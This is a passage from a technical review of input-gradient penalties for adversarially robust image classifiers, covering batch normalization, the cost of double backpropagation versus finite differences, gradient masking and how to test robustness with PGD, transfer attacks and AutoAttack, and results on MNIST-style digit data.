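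*Genome-to-Image Translation* (2026), which generates images of bacteria from their genomes, calls batch normalization mathematically incompatible with its gradient penalty. Five of the seven image networks it compared contain batch normalization. For those five, it used ConvNeXt-Tiny as the critic instead, which has layer normalization and so normalizes each image separately. *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* also leaves batch normalization out of its default critic.

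Classifiers with batch normalization can still benefit from a gradient penalty, although coupling between images in a batch makes the penalty somewhat inexact. Finlay and Oberman gained robustness by training penalized networks of the ResNet family, whose standard design includes batch normalization. Computing g for one image in training mode, then again after replacing the other images in the batch, shows whether the images are coupled. If g changes, the options are layer normalization or fixed batch statistics during the penalty computation.

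A numerical check catches most of the remaining mistakes. It raises one weight by a small amount such as 0.001, recomputes the penalty, and divides the change in the penalty by 0.001. The result is −0.139 for the first weight in the logistic example, and in any smooth network it should match the gradient from the second backward pass. In a ReLU network an occasional mismatch is normal, because the small change may switch a neuron on or off. If the mismatches disappear when a smooth activation replaces ReLU, the code is probably correct.

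## What the second backward pass costs and how finite differences reduce it

In theory and in measurements, a training step with an input-gradient penalty takes about two to three times as long as an ordinary one. Adversarial training with several attack steps takes even longer, so shorter training time is one of the main arguments for the penalty.

### A gradient costs a few forward passes

*Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) credits Phil Wolfe with a general result about reverse-mode differentiation, of which backpropagation is the best-known case. Computing a function's gradient takes at most a constant multiple of the computation needed for the function itself, and the constant does not depend on the number of parameters. This is called the cheap gradient principle. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) puts the constant below 6, and typically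 between 2 and 3.

The principle applies twice to an input-gradient penalty. If the loss takes time F to compute, the input gradient g and its norm take about cF. The norm is a single number, so computing its weight gradient takes about c times as long as computing the norm, or c²F. Ordinary training takes cF, so double backpropagation should take roughly c times as long, or two to three times.

Reverse mode also needs memory. The backward pass uses the values from the forward pass in reverse order, so the program has to store or recompute them. In the worst case, the storage grows in proportion to the number of operations.

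### Counting the passes

Etmann gives a more exact count by tallying how often training applies a layer's linear operation, such as a convolution, or its transpose, because these take most of the time in a convolutional network. For a network with L layers, ordinary training needs L operations forward and L − 1 backward, or 2L − 1 in total. Double backpropagation needs L forward, L backward to the pixels, L to go back through the backward pass and L − 1 to go back through the forward pass, or 4L − 1 in total. With 50 layers, that is 199 operations instead of 99.

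For a penalty on something other than the loss gradient, such as the gradient of one logit, Etmann counts another L − 1 operations, because the loss then needs its own backward pass. A program can avoid this extra pass by adding the gradients of the loss and the penalty at each layer and sending only the sum further back, as automatic differentiation software does when it differentiates the total loss.

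Penalizing the full Jacobian takes far more computation. For each of the C classes, a direct implementation runs a backward pass, backpropagates through it, and then backpropagates through the forward pass. This takes L + C(3L − 1) operations, or 1,540 for 50 layers and 10 classes. Etmann shows how to save almost a third of them when the activations are locally linear, as ReLU is. The last of the three passes is then linear in its starting vector, so the program can add up the starting vectors for all classes and run that pass once. The total, including the loss gradient, falls to 2L − 1 + 2CL, or 1,099. Because the algorithm handles the classes one at a time and deletes what it no longer needs, it uses about as much memory as a single double backpropagation. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, this method still takes about 100,000 operations, a thousand times as many as ordinary training, so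 the random projection described earlier is the practical choice.

The table compares the methods by full passes through the network. A set of activations means the outputs of all layers for one batch.

| Method | Passes per batch | Sets of activations in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 | 1 |
| Double backpropagation | 4 | 2 or more |
| Finite differences | 5 | 2, or 1 with a sixth pass |
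| 7-step adversarial training | 16 | 1 |

Each PGD step takes a forward and a backward pass, so seven steps take 14 passes, and the weight update takes two more. The attack needs little extra memory because the program can discard the activations after each step. Double backpropagation has to keep both the activations and the backward signals, which have the same shapes. A convolutional layer with 64 channels outputs 65,536 four-byte numbers for a CIFAR-10 image, which take 34 megabytes for a batch of 128 images. Thirty such layers take about one gigabyte in ordinary training and two or more with double backpropagation.

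Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues timed the exact penalty on a Swin Transformer using eight V100 GPUs. Ordinary training took 0.749 seconds per batch, training with the penalty took 1.848, and 3-step adversarial training took 2.943. They count two, five and eight passes per batch for these methods, respectively, so each pass took about 0.37 seconds.

Training with the penalty took 2.5 times as long as ordinary training, whereas Etmann's count gives a factor of two. The attention layers may explain part of the difference. A convolution multiplies activations by weights. Ordinary training performs three multiplications per layer (for the output, the gradient passed to the layer below and the weight gradient), and double backpropagation performs six. An attention layer multiplies activations by other activations, so both factors depend on the image, and double backpropagation raises the count from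 three to nine.

### Finite differences

Finlay and Oberman avoid second derivatives by evaluating the loss at a second image. Their method computes the input gradient g as usual and divides it by its length. The result, d = g/‖g‖₂, is the direction of steepest rise that the previous section called u. The program then treats d as a constant and penalizes

((L(x + hd) − L(x)) / h)²

with h = 0.01. To first order, the loss rises by h(g · d) between the two images, and g · d = ‖g‖₂, so the expression approximates ‖g‖₂². The normalization keeps the step short. If the step were hg instead, a gradient of norm 100 would move the image by a distance of 1 rather than 0.01, and the linear approximation would probably fail.

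In the logistic example from the previous section, the loss is 0.2014 at x and 0.2055 at x + hd. The difference divided by h is 0.412, and its square, 0.169, approximates the exact penalty of 0.166. The weight gradient of the approximation is (−0.140, −0.207), and the exact gradient is (−0.139, −0.203).

The weight gradient of this penalty has a simple form:

(2/h²) (L(x + hd) − L(x)) (∇L(x + hd) − ∇L(x))

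It contains two ordinary weight gradients, one at each image, so the program never differentiates a backward pass. Finlay and Oberman say the method takes two regular passes of backpropagation, but the second covers both images. In the table's units, the method takes five passes: a forward and a backward pass at x to find d, a forward pass at x + hd, and a backward pass to the weights for each image.

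Finite differences therefore involve at least as much arithmetic as double backpropagation. They can still be faster because all five passes are ordinary forward or backward passes, which graphics libraries are optimized for. They can also use less memory. If the program repeats the forward pass at x, it can process the two images one after the other and never hold more than one set of activations.

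Unlike double backpropagation, the method subtracts two nearly equal losses, which makes it vulnerable to rounding error. If the gradient norm is 0.5, the losses differ by 0.005. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which is common in fast training, rounds numbers between 1 and 2 to multiples of 0.0078, so it can lose this difference. The second forward pass and both losses therefore need 32-bit arithmetic.

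For attacks within an l-infinity budget, Finlay and Oberman use d = sign(g)/√N, where N is the number of input values. Then

g · d = ‖g‖₁/√N

and the penalty approximates ‖g‖₁²/N. Dividing by √N gives d an l2 length of 1, so that h measures the same distance in both versions. It also changes the meaning of λ, because it is the source of the factor 1/3,072 noted earlier for CIFAR-10. On ImageNet images of 224 by 224 pixels the factor would be 1/150,528, or 0.0000066.

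### Does the approximation error help?

Finlay and Oberman argue that the error in the finite difference makes networks more robust. Their robustness bounds depend on the linearization error as well as on the gradient. The exact penalty only measures the gradient, but the finite difference also contains part of the linearization error:

(L(x + hd) − L(x)) / h ≈ ‖g‖₂ + (h/2)κ

Here κ is the curvature of the loss along d, or how fast the slope changes. With ‖g‖₂ = 0.5 and κ = 5, the squared estimate is 0.276 instead of the true 0.25, so training can lower the penalty by reducing the curvature.

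At h = 0.01 this effect is weak. The curvature must be about 100 times the gradient norm to add as much to the penalty as the gradient does. Negative curvature lowers the penalty (with κ = −5 it is 0.226), so the error term favours a loss that bends downwards along d over a straight one. The finite difference also covers a very small neighbourhood. In the l1 version for CIFAR-10, each colour value moves by 0.00018, about 1/170 of the 8/255 budget.

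Their measurements are consistent with the claim. At an l2 distance of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, they estimated the worst linearization error at 1.80 for the undefended network and 0.02 for the network with the stronger l2 penalty. However, they did not compare against a network trained with exact double backpropagation, so the smaller gradients alone could account for the improvement.

Finite differences may have another advantage in ReLU networks. If a neuron switches on between x and x + hd, the switch changes the difference between the two weight gradients and therefore affects the update. Exact double backpropagation does not capture such switches, as the previous section explained. However, the step is so short that only neurons already very close to switching can contribute.

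### Training times in 2019

Finlay and Oberman found finite differences about 10% faster than double backpropagation on networks sized for MNIST and roughly 50% faster on CIFAR-10 networks. They measured total training times on one GeForce 1080 Ti graphics card for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. All the penalized networks in the table used finite differences.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 (hours) | ImageNet (hours) |
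|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 2.06 | 20.3 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 5.08–5.22 | 32.6–33.9 |
| 7-step adversarial training | 10.8–12.1 | not run |

On CIFAR-10 the penalty multiplied the training time by 2.5, which matches the ratio of five passes to two. Adversarial training multiplied it by 5.3 to 5.9, although it uses eight times as many passes. One reason may be that an attack step needs no weight gradients, so it takes less computation than an ordinary training step. The two adversarially trained networks differed only in their budget, which should not affect the running time, so the gap between their training times of 10.8 and 12.1 hours suggests how much such timings vary.

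The statement that finite differences were "50% faster" on CIFAR-10 is ambiguous. Double backpropagation may have taken one and a half times as long (about 7.7 hours) or twice as long (about 10.3 hours), which is only slightly less than adversarial training took.

On ImageNet the penalty added 60–67% to the training time. Finlay and Oberman write 50%, which is too low for their own figures. The increase is much smaller than on CIFAR-10, perhaps partly because reading and resizing the photographs takes the same time with or without the penalty. Finlay and Oberman ran no multi-step adversarial training on ImageNet because it would have taken too long. They cite earlier projects that needed dozens or hundreds of graphics processors for more than a week.

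The advantage of finite differences over double backpropagation may have shrunk since then. The exact penalty that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues timed in 2024 also took 2.5 times as long as ordinary training. The networks and hardware differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to expect a 50% gain today. Timing a few hundred batches with each method would show which is faster for a particular large model.

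### Second derivatives in 2025 and 2026

Some recent papers still describe penalties on input derivatives as computationally demanding. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) aim to stabilize the maps that show which pixels drove a prediction. They estimate that explicitly controlling the loss's curvature makes training about four times slower, and they call the computation and memory it requires prohibitive at scale. Their timings come from ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The estimate covers curvature penalties, adversarial training and a method that looks for flat minima, so a slowdown factor of 2.5 is a better guide for an input-gradient penalty.

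Attention layers cause a more specific problem. Most large transformers compute attention with FlashAttention, a fused kernel, which is a single graphics-processor routine that combines several operations. It works in small blocks and never stores the full table of scores between all pairs of tokens, the pieces into which a transformer divides its input. *FlashBoB* (Givans, Crawshaw and Liu, 2026) reports that FlashAttention supports the forward pass and the first backward pass, but that a program cannot differentiate through that backward pass. Generic automatic differentiation can do this, but it stores the full tables. For a single attention layer with 12 heads and a batch of four, it ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte processor at 8,192 tokens.

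FlashBoB is a new kernel that computes the same second derivatives exactly, block by block. It reached 262,144 tokens on the same processor. On ten complete models, it was 1.6 to 3.8 times faster than the fastest exact alternative that fitted in memory.

Image classifiers are much less affected because they use few tokens. ViT-B/16 divides a 224-by-224-pixel photograph into 196 patches. With 12 heads and a batch of four, one table of attention scores takes about 7 megabytes, compared with 13 gigabytes for 8,192 tokens. A classifier can therefore use a slower attention kernel that supports second derivatives. *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (2026) similarly used PyTorch's "math" kernel, which supports forward-mode derivatives, for an image generator and found it sufficient.

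Forward-mode differentiation computes exactly the g · d that a finite difference approximates. It does this during a forward pass, with no step size or subtraction, and an ordinary backward pass then gives the weight gradient. *AgentGarten* (2026) uses it for gradient penalties on a model with a large frozen part and a small trainable head. The frozen part runs through a fused forward-mode kernel without a recorded graph, and the program never differentiates FlashAttention's backward pass. A classifier that trains all its layers cannot use this shortcut, because the method does not supply the derivatives needed to train the layers that *AgentGarten* keeps frozen.

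Training across many processors takes extra work. *Large Scale Diffusion Distillation via Score-Regularized Continuous-Time Consistency* (2025) reports that PyTorch's forward-mode function did not support models split across processors with PyTorch's FSDP, so it rewrote each layer to carry the derivative along with the activations. *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* took a simpler approach and applied the function only to the model's top-level blocks. When each processor holds a full copy of the model, the function must be called inside the wrapper that synchronizes the copies, because it cannot handle the synchronization code.

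### The cheaper rival

Single-step adversarial training takes four passes, fewer than finite differences and no more than the lowest count for double backpropagation. At 0.37 seconds per pass, the four passes would take about 1.5 seconds per batch on the Swin Transformer, compared with the 1.85 seconds that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured for the penalty.

Finite differences make the earlier link between the penalty and FGSM training exact. Suppose that the finite difference is not squared, that its direction is sign(g), and that both the step h and the penalty weight equal the budget ε. The objective is then

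L(x) + ε · (L(x + ε sign(g)) − L(x))/ε = L(x + ε sign(g))

which is the loss of FGSM training. The pass at the clean image now only serves to find g, so the fifth pass drops out. FGSM training also takes its difference over the whole budget, whereas Finlay and Oberman's step covers a small fraction of it.

Single-step training can suffer from catastrophic overfitting, in which a network suddenly loses its robustness to PGD while still resisting the one-step attack. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* lists two remedies. One is a random starting point combined with a learning rate that rises and falls during training. The other penalizes differences in direction between nearby input gradients, which requires the second derivatives that single-step training was meant to avoid. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues note that their own penalty needed no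 random start.

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* calls the saving from input-derivative penalties, relative to multi-step PGD, "real but partial". On the Swin Transformer, the penalty took 37% less time than 3-step adversarial training, and on CIFAR-10 it took about half as much time as 7-step training. It saves no time over a single-step method that trains stably, so it is worth using instead only if it gives higher robust accuracy or is easier to tune.

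## Testing whether a small gradient means a robust model

An input-gradient penalty flattens the loss at the training images, but an attacker can use any point within the perturbation budget. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues raised this objection in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), arguing that double backpropagation constrains a network only very near its training examples and so can't solve the problem of adversarial perturbations. Their own defence, defensive distillation, later became the standard example of a method that makes gradients tiny without making the model robust.

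### How far a small gradient reaches

Finlay and Oberman's robustness bound states the objection exactly. It uses a margin loss ℓ(x), which is the highest probability among the wrong classes minus the probability of the right class. This loss is negative when the prediction is right and positive when it is wrong, so an attack has to raise it to zero. For any change v of size at most ε,

ℓ(x + v) ≤ ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖ + ω(ε)

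where the gradient norm is the dual of the attack norm. The last term, ω(ε), is the linearization error. It is the most by which the true loss can exceed the straight-line prediction, taken over all images and all changes up to size ε. If the right-hand side stays below zero, no attack of size ε can succeed. Rearranged, the condition is

(−ℓ(x) − ω(ε)) / ‖∇ℓ(x)‖ ≥ ε

The quantity −ℓ(x) is the loss gap, the amount by which the loss must rise before the prediction changes. A robust image therefore needs a large loss gap, a small gradient and a small linearization error, and the penalty acts directly only on the gradient. (It also acts on the gradient of the cross-entropy, which is related to the gradient of the margin loss but not identical to it.)

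Suppose a network gives the right class a probability of 0.6 and the nearest rival 0.2, a gap of 0.4. Suppose also that the gradient norm is 0.35, the average Finlay and Oberman measured on CIFAR-10 for their network with the stronger l2 penalty. The undefended network averaged 3.05. With a linearization error of 0.02 at an l2 distance of 0.5, the quotient is (0.4 − 0.02)/0.35 = 1.09. This is more than 0.5, so no attack of that size succeeds.

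The gap and the gradient can stay the same while the loss steepens a short way from the image, rising with slope 0.35 for the first 0.1 and slope 3 after that. The loss then reaches zero at a distance of 0.22, so an adversarial example lies well within the budget. At a distance of 0.5 the true loss is 0.835, while the straight line predicts −0.225. The linearization error is therefore at least 1.06, the quotient is −1.9, and the bound gives no guarantee. The network behaves the same at the image in both cases, so the penalty is the same.

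Papernot and colleagues were right that nothing in the penalty forces ω to be small. Training may still make it small, and the estimates are encouraging. With the stronger l2 penalty, the estimated error at a distance of 0.5 was 0.02, the same as for a network adversarially trained at 8/255. With the weaker penalty (λ = 0.1), it was 0.08 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.50 at a distance of 1. So a weak penalty mostly protects the immediate neighbourhood, as the objection predicts, but a strong one protects a larger region.

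### Why the estimates prove little

Nobody can compute ω exactly for any but the simplest networks, because it is a maximum over every image and every allowed change. Finlay and Oberman estimated it from samples. They recorded the largest error in each of many batches, fitted a generalized extreme value distribution (a family of curves that describes the maxima of samples), and took a high value from the fitted curve. If the sampled changes are random, few of them will come near the worst direction, and the estimate will be too low.

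Finlay and Oberman's own attacks showed that their estimated bound was not valid. A valid bound gives an upper limit on the error under any attack. For the CIFAR-10 network with the stronger l1 penalty, the estimated bound on the error at 8/255 was 55.30%, but attacks reached 58.69%. For the weaker l1 penalty at 2/255, the figures were 19.40% and 24.92%. Some images counted as safe under the bound must therefore have had adversarial examples. They acknowledge that the bound fails on some test images because ω is hard to estimate.

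They also tried a cruder bound that replaces the local gradient and ω with the largest gradient norm over all inputs. Under l-infinity attacks it certified no image at any distance. A network's largest gradient norm can be far above its average. In the undefended CIFAR-10 network it was 122, forty times the average.

Randomized smoothing provided a more rigorous check. It certified 37% of CIFAR-10 images at an l2 distance of 0.5 for the network with the stronger l2 penalty, compared with 8% for the undefended network. The certificate doesn't depend on following a gradient, so gradient masking can't inflate it. But it applies to the classifier that averages predictions over noisy copies of the image, not to the network on its own.

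### Two ways to get a small gradient for nothing

Multiplying all the logits by the same positive constant leaves every prediction unchanged, and therefore every adversarial example too, but it can greatly change the loss gradient. The table shows the effect of rescaling the logits in the earlier linear two-class example, where the right class has a probability of 0.9 before rescaling.

| Logits | Probability of the right class | Cross-entropy | Norm of the loss gradient | Distance to the boundary |
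|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by 100 | 0.505 | 0.68 | 0.0099 | 1.10 |
| Divided by 10 | 0.555 | 0.59 | 0.089 | 1.10 |
| Unchanged | 0.900 | 0.105 | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| Multiplied by 10 | 1.000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000000057 | 1.10 |
| Multiplied by 50 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 in 32-bit arithmetic | 1.10 |

Dividing the logits misleads anyone who reads robustness off the gradient norm, but it doesn't stop an attack. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, and in this example they stay the same. The bound isn't misled either, because the loss gap shrinks along with the gradient. (Finlay and Oberman write that the bound goes to zero in this case. For a linear classifier it does not, since the gap and the gradient shrink by nearly the same factor and their quotient settles at the true distance, 1.10.)

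Multiplying the logits stops the attack by masking the gradient. When the gradient is exactly zero, its sign is also zero, so FGSM returns the original image and PGD without a random start never moves. The bound accounts for this through ω, because for some images close to the boundary the margin loss now jumps from almost −1 to almost 1 within a tiny step, which is larger than any loss gap.

Training is more likely to drift towards large logits than small ones. Scaling up the logits lowers the cross-entropy on every image that the network classifies correctly, while scaling them down raises it. Scaling them up also lowers the penalty once the network is fairly confident, meaning a probability above 0.78 in the two-class example. Images that the network gets wrong or is unsure of limit this drift because their gradient grows with the logits, but a network that confidently fits its whole training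 set has no such images.

### The distilled networks

Defensive distillation produces large logits by design. It trains a network whose softmax divides the logits by a temperature T, then trains a second network of the same architecture on the first one's probabilities, at the same temperature. At test time the temperature returns to 1. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, explain that this multiplies the inputs to the softmax by T.

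With a network distilled at T = 100, Papernot and colleagues found an average gradient size below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the ordinary network. They took this as evidence of a smoother model. The success rate of their own attack, which makes large changes to a few pixels, fell from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10 and from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner then divided the logits by T before the softmax. This restored the gradients, and they found the distilled network no more secure than an ordinary one.

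Ross and Doshi-Velez saw the same effect when they compared distillation at T = 50 with their penalty. The vanishing gradients that left most FGSM images unchanged on MNIST also appeared on notMNIST, a set of letter images. On SVHN the gradients did not vanish, and FGSM worked.

They also ran a targeted version of FGSM, which lowers the loss for a chosen wrong label, often the next digit up. When a network assigns probability 1 to the right answer, the difference between its probabilities and the wrong label has an l2 norm of √2, so the gradient can't vanish. The distilled networks were as vulnerable to this attack as the others.

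Comparing the gradient norms for the true label and a wrong label is also a quick test for the saturated softmax that can hide a distilled network's weakness. For distilled networks on MNIST, the two norms differed by many orders of magnitude. For gradient-penalized networks they were similar, and these networks also gave the wrong classes higher probabilities than the other models did, so the penalty had not saturated the softmax. It is safer to compare whole distributions of gradient norms than averages. During training, the distilled networks had the highest average gradient norm of all the defences, because a few images with exploding gradients outweighed the many whose gradients had vanished.

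### A test procedure

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partially. Most of their warning signs follow from the principle that an attacker who knows more about the model, or may change the input more, can always do at least as well as a more restricted one. If a measurement violates this, the stronger attack isn't working properly.

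The test starts with PGD, using many steps and several random starting points. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write that an attack at 8/255 usually needs under 100 or 1,000 steps of 1/255, and they recommend at least 10 starting points. They also advise doubling the number of steps to check that accuracy doesn't fall further. If it does, the attack hadn't converged. Single-step FGSM fooling more images than PGD is a sign of gradient masking. Random starts matter especially for gradient-penalized networks, because training has flattened the loss at the image itself, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found gradients about twice as large nearby.

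Running PGD for more steps doesn't always make the attack stronger. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that PGD with a fixed step size usually stalls after a few iterations. Their variant, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of 2ε and halves it when fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or when the best loss has stopped improving. After each halving, it resumes from the best point found so far. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of six PGD versions on 32 of 43 models.

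The next test replaces the cross-entropy in PGD with a margin loss on the logits, the largest wrong logit minus the right one. This loss comes from Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Its gradient has no factor that shrinks as the model becomes more confident. In the last row of the table above, where the cross-entropy gradient is zero, the margin gradient has a norm of 100. Croce and Hein also divide the margin by the difference between the largest and third-largest logits, which makes the loss independent of the logits' scale. With logits of 10, 4 and 1 and the first class correct, their loss is −6/9 = −0.67, and multiplying all the logits by 50 doesn't change it.

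A sharp fall in accuracy after the switch from cross-entropy to the margin loss means that a saturated softmax was hiding adversarial examples. A small fall is normal. Across the 43 models, the PGD version that most often did best left average robust accuracy at 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the margin loss. Dividing the logits by a constant before the attack is a quick alternative. When Croce and Hein did this to one published CIFAR-10 defence, almost every entry of the gradient was no longer zero, and PGD became far more effective.

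The third test is a transfer attack. Carlini and colleagues recommend building the perturbations on a model as similar as possible to the target, such as the same network without the defence, and also on an adversarially trained model. They suggest using examples that the source model misclassifies with high confidence, because these transfer better. If transferred images fool the target more often than white-box attacks do, the defence is probably masking gradients.

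Athalye and colleagues describe a clear case in which a defence encodes each pixel as a row of zeros and ones and adds adversarial training. It kept 80% accuracy at 0.031 on CIFAR-10 under its designers' white-box attack but only 67% on images transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained model, which was enough to show that something was wrong. A better white-box attack then cut accuracy to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training reached without the encoding.

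In Ross and Doshi-Velez's experiments, gradient-penalized networks passed this test because they were more robust to transferred adversarial images than to white-box ones, but this evidence covers only single-step attacks.

The next step is to run gradient-free attacks. Some estimate the gradient from changes in the model's confidence, and these can fail on a saturated network because the confidence it reports doesn't change. The Boundary Attack needs only the predicted class and moves along the decision boundary, looking for the closest adversarial example. Such attacks often take more than 100,000 queries per image, so it may only be practical to test a few hundred images. They should almost always do worse than gradient-based attacks, both on average and on each image. Any image on which only a gradient-free attack succeeds is worth inspecting individually. Random sampling is a cruder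 version of the same test. If 100,000 random points within the perturbation budget include an adversarial example that PGD missed, PGD is failing.

The fifth test raises ε until accuracy reaches zero. Accuracy should fall steadily. A curve that levels off above zero, or rises anywhere, suggests masking or a faulty attack. According to Carlini and colleagues, an l-infinity change of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognizable, so high accuracy at that budget is not credible. The test takes little compute and immediately exposes masking in the distilled networks, because a zero gradient stays zero at every ε.

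AutoAttack comes last, with its settings fixed in advance. It combines Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy, Auto-PGD on the scale-free margin loss targeting nine wrong classes in turn, the white-box attack FAB, and Square Attack, which uses 5,000 queries and no gradients. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases, and the drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models. If Square Attack succeeds on many images where the gradient-based attacks fail, the gradients are masked. If AutoAttack as a whole is much stronger than the earlier PGD runs, those runs were badly tuned or used the wrong loss.

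AutoAttack belongs at the end of the tests because it uses the same settings for every model. This makes results comparable, and papers from 2026 still report it, but Croce and Hein call it a minimal test, not the ultimate attack. Carlini and colleagues also warn that an ineffective defence could pass every item on their own checklist. The earlier tests help a tester find out why an attack fails and build a better one.

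An image should count as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. If two attacks each fool the model on 40% of images and the two sets don't overlap, robust accuracy is 20%, although testing with either attack alone would give 60%.

### Finlay and Oberman's evidence

Finlay and Oberman claim to have shown that input-gradient penalties don't cause masking. They attacked 1,000 randomly chosen images from each data set with PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack, the Boundary Attack and LogBarrier, an attack that uses information about the decision boundary. For each image they kept the smallest successful change that any of the four attacks found, which is the right way to combine them.

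The four attacks cover the most obvious failures. The Carlini-Wagner attack uses a loss designed for misclassification, and the Boundary Attack uses no gradients, so a saturated softmax would not have defeated all four. The penalized CIFAR-10 networks remained far more robust than the undefended one. With 1,000 images, an error near 59% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, much too small to explain the difference.

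The claim of no masking is still stronger than the evidence. PGD found the closest adversarial image for most test images, but one of the other three attacks found it for what Finlay and Oberman call a significant portion. They don't break these cases down by attack or by network. If the Boundary Attack often did best on penalized networks but seldom on the undefended one, that would be a sign of masking by Carlini and colleagues' criterion. If the Carlini-Wagner attack did best, PGD might only have used a weaker loss. They also don't report the number of PGD steps or restarts, and they ran no transfer attacks.

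Their results rule out a collapse like that of the distilled networks, but the reported robust accuracy could still be several points too high. AutoAttack did not exist in 2019. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used it in 2024 to test their ImageNet networks, and the robustness largely held up. This is better evidence that an input-gradient penalty can work without gradient masking.

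## Robust accuracy on MNIST and other digit images

An input-gradient penalty makes MNIST networks much more robust to changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, but apparently not to changes of up to 0.3, the usual limit. Yu, Xu and colleagues (*Towards Robust Training of Neural Networks by Regularizing Adversarial Gradients*, 2018) trained a network with Ross and Doshi-Velez's penalty and attacked it in ten small steps. It kept 87.9% accuracy at 0.1 and none at 0.3. Ross and Doshi-Velez's own experiments had looked more promising because they measured accuracy with single-step attacks, many of them transferred from other networks.

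### Three data sets and four networks

Ross and Doshi-Velez used MNIST, notMNIST (images of letters) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). They converted the SVHN images to greyscale and normalized their contrast. They trained the same small network on all three datasets. It has two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters of 5 by 5 pixels, then pooling and a fully connected layer of 1,024 neurons. Training ran for 15,000 batches of 256 images, which is 64 passes through MNIST. The network has batch normalization, so the penalty was inexact, though the error is probably small with batches this large.

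The experiments compared the penalized network with an undefended one, a distilled one (temperature 50) and an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training averaged the loss on clean images and on FGSM images with a step of 0.3. It computed the FGSM step from the network's predicted label instead of the true label to avoid label leaking, in which a network can learn to infer the true label from the perturbation and then classify attacked images more accurately than clean ones.

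They chose λ by the rule described earlier, which selects the network most accurate on transferred FGSM images among those that keep at least 97% of normal clean accuracy. If the undefended network is 99.2% accurate, the minimum is 96.2%, so the rule would allow almost five times as many errors. In practice clean accuracy barely changed. The bigger problem is that the rule optimizes λ for transferred images, and the penalized networks then did best on that test. A different λ might have done better under white-box attack.

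Some limit on the loss of clean accuracy is necessary, though. On SVHN, a larger λ gave smaller gradients and higher accuracy under FGSM, but the networks took longer to learn the clean images. When λ was too large, they were equally accurate on clean and attacked images, because the penalty had lowered their clean accuracy too.

### Transferred images and white-box attacks

Ross and Doshi-Velez computed FGSM images on each of the four networks and tested every network on all four sets, so each network faced one white-box attack and three transfer attacks. They plotted the accuracies against ε but did not give them in a table.

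The penalized networks resisted transferred adversarial images well on all three data sets. Adversarial training was sometimes slightly better up to ε = 0.3, the step size used in its training, and the penalty was generally better beyond that. On MNIST this lead matters less than it seems because larger perturbations can change the digit itself, as Tramèr and colleagues found.

The white-box results were weaker. Ross and Doshi-Velez wrote that their penalized models "seem vulnerable to white-box attacks", yet concluded that the penalty increases robustness at least as much as adversarial training. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, Ross's thesis on the same experiments, reports that the penalized networks were more robust than undefended ones under white-box FGSM, but that their accuracy fell faster with ε than that of the adversarially trained networks.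 The claim that the penalty matches adversarial training holds only for transferred images.

Robust accuracy also depends on which network the attacker uses to make the images. FGSM images made for a penalized network fooled all the other networks about as well as they fooled the penalized one, most clearly on SVHN. The thesis explains that penalized gradients are smaller, so the attack needs a larger change, but they point towards changes that affect every network. An attacker who expects a penalized target can therefore train a penalized network and use it to make the images.

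On SVHN, Ross and Doshi-Velez also trained a network with both the penalty and adversarial training. This network was the most accurate under white-box FGSM and on adversarial images transferred from ordinary networks. There was a slight label-leaking effect, which they suspected came from the penalty's use of the true label. When a network does better on attacked images than on clean ones, the attack is not finding the most damaging change, so part of the white-box gain may be an artefact. No network, including the combined one, withstood adversarial images made for a penalized network.

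Gradient penalties and adversarial training seem to work differently. On MNIST at ε = 0.4, the penalized and adversarially trained networks misclassified largely different subsets of the FGSM images made to attack the adversarially trained network. Ross and Doshi-Velez suggested combining the predictions of differently defended networks, which might help against adversarial images transferred from another network, unless that network was itself trained with a gradient penalty.

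### Ten runs on three architectures

Seck and colleagues trained three ReLU networks on MNIST and repeated every experiment ten times. Model A has three convolutional layers before its output layer, model B has two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and model C has only fully connected layers. The researchers penalised the l1 norm of the gradient of every output, rather than the loss gradient, because the loss gradient shrinks on well-classified images. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy under white-box FGSM at 0.3 over the ten runs.

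| λ | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22.6% ± 5.0 | 3.2% ± 0.8 | 13.7% ± 6.6 |
| 1 | 28.8% ± 9.3 | 3.0% ± 1.1 | 20.0% ± 5.6 |
| 10 | 46.0% ± 10.2 | 3.7% ± 0.7 | 18.2% ± 10.0 |
| 25 | 45.0% ± 4.4 | 4.7% ± 1.9 | 25.8% ± 12.0 |
| 50 | 45.1% ± 5.4 | 6.4% ± 3.3 | 29.9% ± 14.2 |

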